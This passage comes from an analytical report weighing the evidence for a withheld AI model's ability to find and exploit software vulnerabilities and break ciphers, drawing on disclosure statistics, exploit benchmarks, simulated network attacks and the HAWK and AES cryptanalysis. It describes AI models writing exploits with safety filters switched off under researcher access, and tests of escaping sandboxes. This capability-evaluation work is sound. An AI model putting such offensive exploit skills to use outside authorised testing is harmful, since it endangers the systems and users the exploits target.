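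The 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Intel and Adobe, could buy those public models, so a comparison with them is a better test of what the withheld model added. Compared with them, the increase is about 40%, and the interval includes zero. The figure is lower partly because this comparison ends in May, before the biggest rise. The estimates against Chinese firms were also modest in April and May. Some of the 26 may have been among the unnamed organisations with access from the start, which would make the difference look smaller than it was.

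Oracle was not a launch partner, but its disclosures rose from 28 a month before the launch to 719 a month between June and September, about 26 times as many. Among Glasswing firms, Google's disclosures grew fastest, from 70 a month to 671, or about 10 times as many. Oracle may have received Mythos Preview through the June expansion, or it may have used other tools. Its growth is evidence for the model if it had access, but otherwise shows that a company could match the partners without it.

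Along with access to the model, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and companies that had publicly joined a programme to secure the world's software had good reason to assign staff to it and publish the results. A company with the same budget and a public model would also have found more flaws than before. Publicity alone is a weaker explanation for the difference between the groups, because Chinese firms and the people who study their products heard the same news. The Glasswing firms' disclosures also began to rise in March, before the announcement, although news of the model had leaked by then.

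Some of the best evidence is who found the vulnerabilities. The Glasswing firms' own security teams found about 4 published vulnerabilities per firm each month before they had access to Mythos Preview and 32 afterwards. This eightfold rise is what one would expect if the model worked, but it makes up only about a third of the total increase. Vulnerabilities credited to individuals with no listed employer rose from 11 to 33 per firm each month, and those individuals had no access to the model under the programme. Better public models and greater interest in bug-hunting are more plausible explanations for that part of the increase.

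Some outside researchers may also have switched to other companies' code because of the competition. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code. The decline may partly reflect an earlier trend. If researchers did switch, this raised the count for the 26 non-Chinese firms and made the programme's effect look smaller than it was.

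The evidence indicates that Glasswing access, with everything that came with it, raised the number of vulnerabilities the partners disclosed, probably by a large amount. It isn't enough to calculate a precise figure for the effect of Mythos Preview alone. To measure that, Anthropic would have had to give some applicants the withheld model and others a public one, with the same budget, and preferably assign the models at random.

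### Records that name an AI finder

Lbath and colleagues found that CVE records across all software more than doubled, from 39,638 in January to October 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Six issuers accounted for two-thirds of the rise: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft. The share of records rated critical or high severity also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. They found a similar shift within the same issuers and the same types of flaw, so a change in who was publishing cannot explain the increase in severity.

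Project Glasswing's named firms can account for only a small part of the worldwide increase in disclosures. Mosk's main estimate implies roughly 470 extra disclosures a month, or about 3,300 from April to October, which is 7% of the 50,000 additional records. Even if the model caused the whole rise at those 13 firms, the share would be about 16%. These rough figures leave out the unnamed organisations with access and most of what Anthropic found in open-source code, but Mythos Preview is still unlikely to have directly caused most of the increase.

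Few records name an AI system as the finder. Lbath and colleagues counted 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, up from 268 in 2025. These made up 2.4 to 2.8% of all records in each quarter. If the credits are taken at face value, AI would explain only about 4% of the year's growth.

The survey's figure is a minimum, and AI's real share could be many times higher, because only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder. AI's share would be about 2.6% if it found none of the flaws in the other 57%, and about 60% if it found all of them. Even 60% isn't an upper limit, because someone who used a model to find a flaw can take the credit without mentioning the model.

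The gaps are also largest where an effect might be expected. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, while those from third-party issuers rose 1.6 times. A company that finds a flaw in its own product often credits nobody. Mosk found that Oracle's advisories named a finder for 9% of its vulnerabilities and Apple's for 97%. A large internal scan with Mythos Preview could add hundreds of records without changing the count of AI finders.

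The age of the disclosed bugs offers indirect evidence. Lbath and colleagues found that critical and high-severity bugs at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. People and fuzzers had already had at least a decade to find these bugs, which suggests that search tools had improved. But most of the increase reflects the overall rise in records, and outside the Linux kernel, the bug's age is known for only 2 to 3% of records. A bug's age also doesn't show whether a withheld model or a public one found it.

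### Did attacks follow?

So far, the number of attacks has not risen with the number of records, although more disclosures could mean more attacks on unpatched machines. Garrity, in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted about 200 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025.

The evidence is mixed on whether attackers now exploit flaws sooner after publication. Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. Lbath and colleagues found no such drop in the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Looking only at flaws that CISA added no more than 90 days after the CVE record appeared, they found that the median delay has stayed between 2 and 5 days each year since 2022. Garrity's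 figure includes flaws published years earlier, so it can fall just because attackers turn to newer flaws.

Mosk found that before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. Afterwards, this rate fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms. It fell because the firms disclosed many more vulnerabilities, not because attackers exploited fewer of them. Both before and after the launch, the firms together disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months. The numbers are small, but they make a doubling of such cases unlikely.

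The Glasswing firms' flaws looked about as dangerous as before, but attackers did not make more use of them. FIRST publishes a score that predicts how likely each vulnerability is to be exploited, and Mosk found that the average score for these firms' flaws hardly changed. The number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds compared with the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures, although that estimate is imprecise.

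Garrity also looked for attacks on flaws found with AI. He combined his own list of Anthropic's disclosures with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative and found evidence of attacks on 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities, or 1.3%. He traced 126 published CVE records to Anthropic's findings, and attackers had exploited one of those vulnerabilities, the flaw in the publishing software Ghost.

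He notes that 1.3% is close to the overall rate for the half-year, 1.4%, but the two percentages measure different things. The overall rate is the number of flaws newly exploited in the period, including older flaws, divided by the number of records published in it. The AI rate is the share of a fixed list of flaws that has been exploited, and many flaws on that list may have been public for only a few weeks. Because the AI rate is based on just 14 cases, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 0.8 to 2.2%. The figures give no reason to think that flaws found with AI are unusually attractive to attackers, but they can't rule out a moderate difference.

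A low exploitation rate is also very weak evidence about how capable the model is. Attackers choose flaws that work against their targets, and they can ignore a sophisticated new flaw if an old WordPress plugin gets them in. The rate would be low if the model found only trivial bugs, but also if it found dangerous flaws early enough for companies to fix them before anyone else noticed. Garrity concludes that the capabilities have been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", but his evidence on this point concerns what attackers did, and most of them had no access to the model.

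If Mythos Preview were finding flaws before attackers did, the number of zero-days used against the Glasswing firms' products should eventually fall. Mosk found no change by May. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in the months after it. The firms also see only about four a month combined, so even a large fall would be hard to detect this early.

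## How much better is the withheld model than public ones?

A vulnerability report can show that a model found a flaw, but not that other models would have missed it. With the same code and budget, a public model might have found many of the same flaws, even very old ones, because some flaws survive only because nobody checked the code. Carlini and colleagues draw that lesson from the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, noting that a model can check every important file, including those people skip because they assume someone has already looked. They also expected that companies could find many hundreds of vulnerabilities with the models already on sale.

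To measure the gap, testers have to give several models the same task. In the tests published since April, Mythos Preview has a moderate lead at finding flaws and a much larger one at writing exploits. Its lead over Anthropic's public models is far larger than its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced.

### AISLE's test with small models

AISLE ran one of the first comparisons within days of the announcement. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by the company's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes how AISLE gave flaws from Anthropic's post to small, cheap models. Most of these models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

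AISLE showed eight models only the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw. In the prompt, AISLE explained that the function handled login data from the network and that the length field came from the incoming message. Each model could reply only once and had no tools. All eight found the overflow, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (fragments of words).

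The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. OpenBSD compares positions in a data stream by subtracting one 32-bit number from another, which gives the wrong result when the two are about two billion apart. An attacker can choose a position that appears to lie both before and after the expected range. The system then empties a list and tries to add to its last entry, which no longer exists, and the machine crashes. Only GPT-OSS-120b reconstructed the whole chain. Qwen3 32B correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but rated the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort calls this pattern a "jagged frontier" because a model's rank on one security task is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

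A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after the fix. AISLE responded by running models three times on each version of the code and added the results to its post on 9 April. The table shows the six models with complete results.

| Model | Reported a flaw in the original code | Reported a flaw in the patched code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
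| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three of the six models reported a flaw every time, in both vulnerable and patched code, so their perfect detection scores don't show that they can tell the two apart. Across all six models, 12 of the 18 runs on patched code produced false alarms. If one function in a thousand had a flaw like this, a scan with that error rate would raise over 600 false alarms for each real flaw. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a function made safe by a single added check is unusually hard to judge. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes, but a model with a one-in-three false alarm rate would still have about a 30% chance of raising none in three runs.

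### How much of the work is search?

The main objection to AISLE's test is that it removed most of the search. A commenter in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared it to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding a needle in a haystack. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated? Yes and no*, adds that the models received hints about what to look for. For example, AISLE suggested in some prompts that the models consider how numbers wrap around, which is the key to the OpenBSD flaw.

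Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on what these models would do in a fully autonomous scan. He replies that a well-designed scaffold narrows the search anyway, and that Anthropic's does too. This is partly right, but Anthropic's scaffold narrows the search only to a file, which can contain thousands of lines, and the prompt doesn't specify what kind of flaw to expect.

AISLE also argues that cheap models can make up for weaker reasoning by searching everything. Its *System Over Model* describes a small-model scanner that takes about 60 seconds per file, including filtering the results. Running on a laptop with 100 files in parallel, it covered a thousand-file program in ten minutes. This answers the objection that searching everything takes too long. Whether such a scan is useful depends on how many real flaws it finds and how many false alarms get past the filter.

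David and Gervais (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, giving three models whole files of 518 to 4,461 lines and no hints. They chose six flaws that Anthropic had attributed to Mythos Preview or that public evidence strongly linked to it. Each model made three attempts per flaw, with read-only tools and no internet access.

GPT-5.5 identified the intended flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts. A Claude model did so once, and Kimi K2 never did. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives belongs to Opus 4 from May 2025, so this result is probably weak evidence about Anthropic's public models of 2026.

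Kimi K2's results depended on how much code it had to search. It found the FreeBSD flaw every time AISLE showed it the right function, but missed it in all three attempts when David and Gervais gave it the right files. GPT-5.5 found it in all three attempts, at an average cost across the experiment of about $3.40 per attempt. At that price, one pass over 500 files would cost about $1,700, so a public model could probably have found the flaw in an affordable search. Sorting the results would have taken more work, because GPT-5.5 submitted 16 candidate flaws in 18 attempts and most were not the target flaw.

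No model found the OpenBSD flaw, the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw or a flaw in Linux. Three attempts are too few to conclude that the models could not find these flaws, because a model with a 10% chance per attempt would miss three times in a row 73% of the time. Each stage of an attempt also had a 15-minute limit, while Anthropic had run its scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD. Mythos Preview was not tested, so nobody knows how it would have scored under the same limits.

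AISLE's scanner can use models from several developers, so the company stands to gain if, as Fort argues, "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". But AISLE published its transcripts, so outsiders can check the answers. Its record supports the argument better than the small-model test does. Fort counts more than 180 CVE records across over 30 projects since mid-2025, all without relying on Mythos Preview. Public models can also find zero-days when nobody asks them to. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of attacks on web applications, GPT-5.5 came across an unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular AI image generation tool, that the testers had not planted or listed.

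Anthropic's own figures also suggest a moderate gap in discovery. The technical report it published with Mythos Preview includes results for CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% and Opus 4.6 on 67%.

In another internal test, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control of the program. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers, roughly twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also reached tier 5 on ten programs, while Opus 4.6 never got beyond tier 3.

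### The Firefox exploit test

In Anthropic's best-known comparison, the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. Carlini and colleagues add that Mythos Preview gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

The test used 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla had since fixed. Anthropic gave the model five attempts per group, 250 in total. In each attempt, the model had to work out which crashes were useful, choose one and write code that copied a secret file. Ordinary JavaScript cannot do this, so success meant the model had broken out of the JavaScript engine. *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the report, gives success rates of 72.4% for Mythos Preview and 0.8% for Opus 4.6.

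None of the 181 exploits would have taken over an ordinary user's computer by itself. The tests left out the browser's sandbox, which normally stops a web page's code from freely reading the user's files. A real attacker would still need a second flaw to escape it.

Anthropic found that almost all of the 181 successes used the same two bugs, even when the model started from a different group of crashes. When Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs, Mythos Preview's success rate fell sharply but stayed above the other Claude models' rates. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one of them and could not do so reliably.

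Four bugs against one better measures how widely the skill applies, and 181 against two better measures reliability. Both favour Mythos Preview. But Anthropic designed, ran and graded the test, and compared the model only with its own earlier models. The test therefore supports the claim that Mythos Preview was a large step forward for Anthropic, but it doesn't show how far ahead of other companies' models it was.

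### The benchmark of 898 vulnerabilities

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test that includes OpenAI's models. University researchers designed it, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and some help running the experiments. It covers 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel.

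For each flaw, the model receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use these to write an exploit that retrieves a secret only unauthorised code can reach. An AI judge then checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Each model had one attempt of up to two hours per flaw. In the main test, the researchers switched off the programs' standard defences. They also switched off the AI companies' safety filters through access schemes for security researchers.

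| Model | Exploited the intended flaw | Exploited any flaw | Intended Linux flaws only | Intended flaw, with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 1 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the measure. It exploited 31% more of the intended flaws, but its lead fell to 8% when any route to the secret counted. GPT-5.5 did better on Linux, where Wang and colleagues consider success an especially strong sign of advanced skill. With the defences switched back on, Mythos Preview had more than twice as many successes as GPT-5.5. This measure is the closest of the four to a real attack, although the researchers repeated only the tasks that a model had already solved without defences.

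Mythos Preview's overall lead over GPT-5.5 is too large to put down to luck. Both models solved 91 tasks, while another 66 were solved only by Mythos Preview and 29 only by GPT-5.5. Someone with access only to GPT-5.5 could therefore still have exploited some flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

The set-up may have favoured Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself. Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, but Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that all models had identical prompts. Nobody has published a comparison showing how much the extra file helped.

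Only a Claude judge checked the trials that Anthropic ran, while two judges checked the other models' trials. In a comparison with human experts, the Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, it would have added only about five successes to Mythos Preview's 157, so the choice of judge can't explain the lead.

The time limit, by contrast, probably understated Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes. Because of the cost, they did not test GPT-5.5 with the longer limit, so the gap between the two leading models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could be wider or narrower with more time.

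Opus 4.7's low score is a reason not to treat these scores as measures of ability alone. It was newer than Opus 4.6 but solved fewer tasks, and it often stopped early after concluding that a flaw could not be exploited. Training a model to be cautious could also lower its score. The access schemes removed the filters around the models but not any caution learned in training.

### Other tests of exploit writing

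ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 flaws in V8 with the engine's own sandbox switched on. It divides an attack into 16 steps and checks each one automatically. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard scaffold, though one did on two flaws with a private scaffold. Anthropic ran the Claude models, and the benchmark's creators verified the transcripts.

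The gap looks smaller when partial progress counts. According to Mosk, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gives Mythos Preview an ExploitBench score of 57.2, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in late May. The score reflects the share of attack goals a model achieved. A rival can complete many early steps and still never succeed at the highest level, so "21 to zero" exaggerates the difference in skill. It may still be a good measure of the difference in danger, because an attacker gains little from an exploit that fails at the last step.

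Cheng and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models on 12 attacks on smart contracts that became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Much of the gap arose because only Mythos Preview broke all 12 contracts. With so few contracts, one or two large ones can determine the result.

### Attacks on a simulated network

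The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models can carry out a whole attack. Its simulated attack on a company network takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, completing 3 of 10 runs in April. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises.

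AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, which completed 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10, the same as the April checkpoint. With so few runs, the newer checkpoint's advantage over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. Because the name "Mythos Preview" covers more than one version, reports of test results need to identify the version as well as the name.

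The network had no active defenders, whereas on a real one, security staff or monitoring software might notice an intruder at any of the 32 steps. Anthropic's conclusion from tests by unnamed outside partners is similarly limited. It says Mythos Preview could attack small company networks with weak security. The model failed on a network that simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. But its performance was still rising when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit might have changed some of these results.

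### What later models revealed about the April claims

The release of GPT-5.5 gave outsiders a rival to compare with Mythos Preview. The comparison supports Anthropic's claim that its model was unusually good at writing exploits. It also shows that the April announcement used a weak baseline. Carlini and colleagues gave comparative figures only for Anthropic's own models and wrote that Opus 4.6 had a success rate near zero. Wang and colleagues also found that Opus 4.6 rarely succeeded, exploiting only 15 of the 898 flaws they tested. But GPT-5.4, which was already available when Anthropic made the announcement, exploited 54.

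Mythos Preview therefore beat the best public model of early April by a factor of about three in that benchmark, rather than the factor of ten that a comparison with Opus 4.6 suggests. With defences on, the factor was 15, but that figure is very imprecise because GPT-5.4 succeeded only three times.

How long the lead lasted depends on the test. GPT-5.5 matched the April checkpoint on AISI's network, so the lead there was 16 days, measured between public dates. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was still ahead of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 seven weeks after the announcement. These dates measure the lead that outsiders could see. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview since February, and OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it.

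The tests also compare the models' abilities rather than what the public can do with them. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and the filters stopped 88% of attempts before the model took its first action. The researchers used ordinary prompts, so a determined attacker might do better. But most users had about as little access to GPT-5.5's exploit-writing ability as to Mythos Preview's.

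On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's next release, Claude Fable 5, came out 18 days later, but sceptics still could not use it to repeat the April exploits because of its safeguards. They could use it only to check Anthropic's claims about its general abilities.

Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filters. Lbath and colleagues find that, within months of the leading companies' systems, open-weight models could find and confirm flaws with comparable autonomy. Researchers could use them to repeat Anthropic's April searches on the code as it stood then, with the same budget. This check becomes less reliable with each new generation, because a model trained after the advisories came out may reproduce the flaws from its training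 data instead of finding them.

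## Are proofs and broken ciphers better evidence than vulnerabilities?

Anthropic had to keep most of Mythos Preview's vulnerability findings secret until someone wrote a patch. A developer can immediately publish a full proof of a theorem, or a full attack on a cipher that nobody uses yet, because neither endangers anyone. Some of these results are also very easy to check. Anyone can run an attack and see whether it recovers a secret key, and software can check every step of a formal proof. Outsiders can therefore be more confident that these results are correct than they can be with most vulnerability reports, but they still learn little about how much the work cost or how much of it the model did.

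### The attack on HAWK

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A digital signature lets a computer confirm who sent a message. HAWK was not in use, but it was a serious candidate for a future standard. In May, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, had listed it among the schemes still under review.

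A HAWK secret key is a two-by-two matrix B, and the public key is the product Q = B\*B, where B\* is B with its rows and columns exchanged and each entry conjugated. An attacker who finds any matrix with the same product can forge signatures. With ordinary whole numbers, for example, B might have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which gives a Q with the rows (5, 3) and (3, 2). The matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (2, 1) gives the same Q, so it would also work. Anyone can check a proposed key by multiplying it out and comparing the result with Q. In HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a target for attackers, each entry contains 256 whole numbers, which makes a key very hard to find, but checking one still takes only a multiplication.

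Attackers treat the problem as a search in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The work needed to find the shortest step between two grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The best earlier attack on HAWK-256 needed searches in about 211 dimensions. Straznickas and Weis prove in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that 129 dimensions are enough.

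Their attack uses a symmetry. The 256 numbers in each entry are coefficients of the powers of ζ, and replacing ζ with −ζ changes the sign of every odd power. Applying this change to the secret key B gives τ(B), and the matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B) relates the two. Computing V from this formula requires B, which the attacker doesn't have, but V also satisfies equations that contain only the public key. The solutions to these equations form a 256-dimensional lattice in which V is one of the 258 shortest vectors. A known algorithm finds those vectors, and a simple test identifies V up to its sign. A method that Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles published in 2025 then turns V into a working key.

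Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the expected work of attacking HAWK-256 fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The technical paper gives the old figure as 2⁶², which would make the factor about 17 million. The discrepancy matters little because Straznickas and Weis ran the attack and recovered the secret keys for two HAWK-256 public keys. The Hacker News (2026) gives the attack's expected time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

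The larger versions that NIST was considering are still impractical to attack. The estimated number of basic operations needed to break HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which would take about ten million years at a billion billion operations per second. Anthropic did not attempt that attack, so the claim about HAWK-512 depends on the proof and the estimate.

### Who checked it

Anthropic's code signs a message with the recovered key and checks the signature with HAWK's reference software. Users can also generate and attack a fresh key, which rules out Anthropic having prepared an easy one. The Hacker News found no independent reproduction when it looked on 29 July.

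HAWK's designers provided the best confirmation of the attack. Anthropic shared it with them in June, and they reviewed it before publication. On 29 July, they confirmed that it roughly halved the size of the lattice searches an attacker needed, and they withdrew HAWK from the competition. Doubling the parameters would have restored the security but made HAWK uncompetitive, so the designers had a strong reason to look for a mistake.

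Another attack on HAWK shows why running the code matters. In June, four researchers had claimed a stronger result, that an ordinary computer could recover HAWK keys in polynomial time, with the work growing only as a fixed power of the key size. Their argument depended on four assumptions they had not tested. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes a two-day attempt to implement the attack with two public models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts.

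A key step worked in 17 of 2,467 trials at a toy size of 8 and in none of 51 trials at size 16. The failures at size 16 are weak evidence, because 51 trials would all fail about 70% of the time even at the earlier success rate. Stronger evidence came from a number that largely determines how many attempts the attack needs. It rose about 360-fold when the size doubled, while the claimed attack should have needed only about eight times as many attempts. Saarinen traced the problem to one of the four assumptions, and Cong Ling, one of the four researchers, later acknowledged that this assumption was invalid.

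### The attack on AES that nobody can run

Anthropic's other July result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study weakened versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. Mythos Preview improved an attack on the seven-round version. At one stage, the earlier attack had to try 256 possible values, and the model found a mathematical fingerprint that is the same for all of them. Anthropic estimates that the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster, after accounting for the work of computing the fingerprint.

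Nobody can carry out the AES attack, because it requires the encryptions of about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under one secret key. Anthropic ran a complete version against a small AES-like cipher with a 24-bit key. For real AES, it measured parts of the attack and projected the total. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify but that it isn't clear how real the AES speedup is.

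The model also needed persistent prompting. It insisted that nobody could improve on the known attacks, until a researcher wrote that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The researcher then sent three substantive prompts over three days, telling it to stop looking for simple attacks, to keep the same target and to do proper research. The prompts contained no cryptographic ideas, but the researcher supplied the judgement that the problem was worth pursuing.

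Anthropic says each result cost roughly $100,000 at its API prices. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify. The human operator was not a lattice specialist and mainly gave advice on managing the project. The AES attack took the model about a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in it, and Anthropic counts several hundred hours for learning the subject, checking the claim and preparing the paper. At an assumed $100 an hour, 500 hours of staff time would add $50,000 to the cost.

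Anthropic published the model's reasoning from the session in which it found the main AES idea, but its post includes no similar record for HAWK. Outsiders so have better evidence that the model thought of the AES attack than that it thought of the HAWK one, although they have better evidence that the HAWK attack works. Anthropic also described an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack takes under an hour on a desktop computer, but readers could not check it because Anthropic was still studying it and had not yet released the details.

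Developers also cannot always publish attacks on ciphers immediately. Anthropic held back the HAWK attack for at least four weeks while it consulted the designers, the US government and companies. An attack on a widely used cipher could take much longer to disclose safely, because every product that relied on it would need a replacement cipher.

### How new was the HAWK attack?

HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, but the attack mostly combines known methods. Van Gent and Pulles had already shown that a suitable symmetry would weaken HAWK, but they had not found one. Saarinen says HAWK's designers knew most of the attack's ingredients well, and Green, in a blog post, also found no fundamentally new mathematics in it.

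The model seems to have beaten specialists to a result that they might have reached themselves. Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) submitted a smaller improvement, *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, on 30 July, two days after Anthropic's announcement. For HAWK-256, their method needs searches in up to 193 dimensions, compared with 129 for Anthropic's. The submission date doesn't show whether they started before the announcement. Ling wrote on NIST's forum that his group had proposed a related method at a conference earlier in the year and that AI had outpaced it.

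HAWK is still a better test of the model than a flaw in software Anthropic picked. NIST and HAWK's designers had published the target and its expected strength beforehand, so Anthropic could not lower the standard after seeing the result. But Anthropic could choose which successes to announce, and it did not say how many other schemes the model had tried and failed to break.

The HAWK result also doesn't show that public models couldn't have produced it. Saarinen, who works at a university and uses commercial coding tools, reports that his AI experiments led to a new attack on some versions of McEliece, an older encryption scheme. He recovered the secret keys for five challenges from a contest that ended in 2024 and published the keys for anyone to check. Recovering one of them took just over six minutes on a laptop. These versions have parameters unusually favourable to an attacker, and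 the attack doesn't threaten the standard version, but it is original cryptanalysis, apparently done without Mythos Preview. A fair comparison would give public models the HAWK problem as it stood in early June, with the same $100,000 budget.

### What a formal proof settles

Most mathematical proofs don't come with a program to run, so mathematicians have to review them, which is convincing but slow. For example, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

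The programming language Lean can replace much of this work. An author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small trusted program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the code, or on how persuasive the accompanying explanation is.

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from a model it had not yet released, each with a Lean proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that each problem had been open for at least ten years. That is good evidence that the results are new, because mathematicians had publicly listed the problems as unsolved, although they may have overlooked an earlier solution.

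The main problem is that the theorem in the code may differ from the one in the paper. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the author has declared the numbers to be natural numbers, which can't be negative. A formula with a subtraction can therefore have a different meaning in Lean than in a journal. An author might also accidentally include conditions that nothing satisfies, which makes the theorem true but empty. Lean would accept a correct proof of either statement. Readers should also check whether the proof assumes anything beyond Lean's standard axioms. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

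Saarinen's slides show a theorem from OpenAI's code about the difficulty of finding nearby points in a lattice. The statement shown is only a few lines long, but it relies on terms such as "NPHardPromise", which OpenAI defined elsewhere. An expert has to read those definitions to confirm that OpenAI proved what it claims, but this is far quicker than checking the whole proof.

The Lean code also can't show whether a person or the model came up with a proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, while the model produced the mathematical arguments. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish its prompts. OpenAI released an account of how the model reached each proof, but a model wrote it from reasoning records that the company kept private.

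The stated cost, like the cost of finding a vulnerability, is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed. Willison reports that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but gave no number for failed attempts. If it had spent $2,000 on each of 200 problems and solved ten, the average cost of a solution would be $40,000. The Next Web mentions roughly $2,000 without making clear that this is the cost per result, so some readers may have taken it for the total.

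A much larger release would be harder to check. If a developer published 700 manuscripts and each took only 40 hours to check, one expert working full-time would need about 16 years. Formal proofs would remove much of that work, but experts would still have to compare each formal statement with the claim in the manuscript. Manuscripts without formal proofs would be more like Anthropic's candidate findings than its confirmed ones.

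### When a true result has the wrong credit

A result can be correct even if the wrong party gets the credit. For example, a developer might announce that its model helped discover a new enzyme system, and a university group might reply that it had already studied the system for years and shared its findings with the model.

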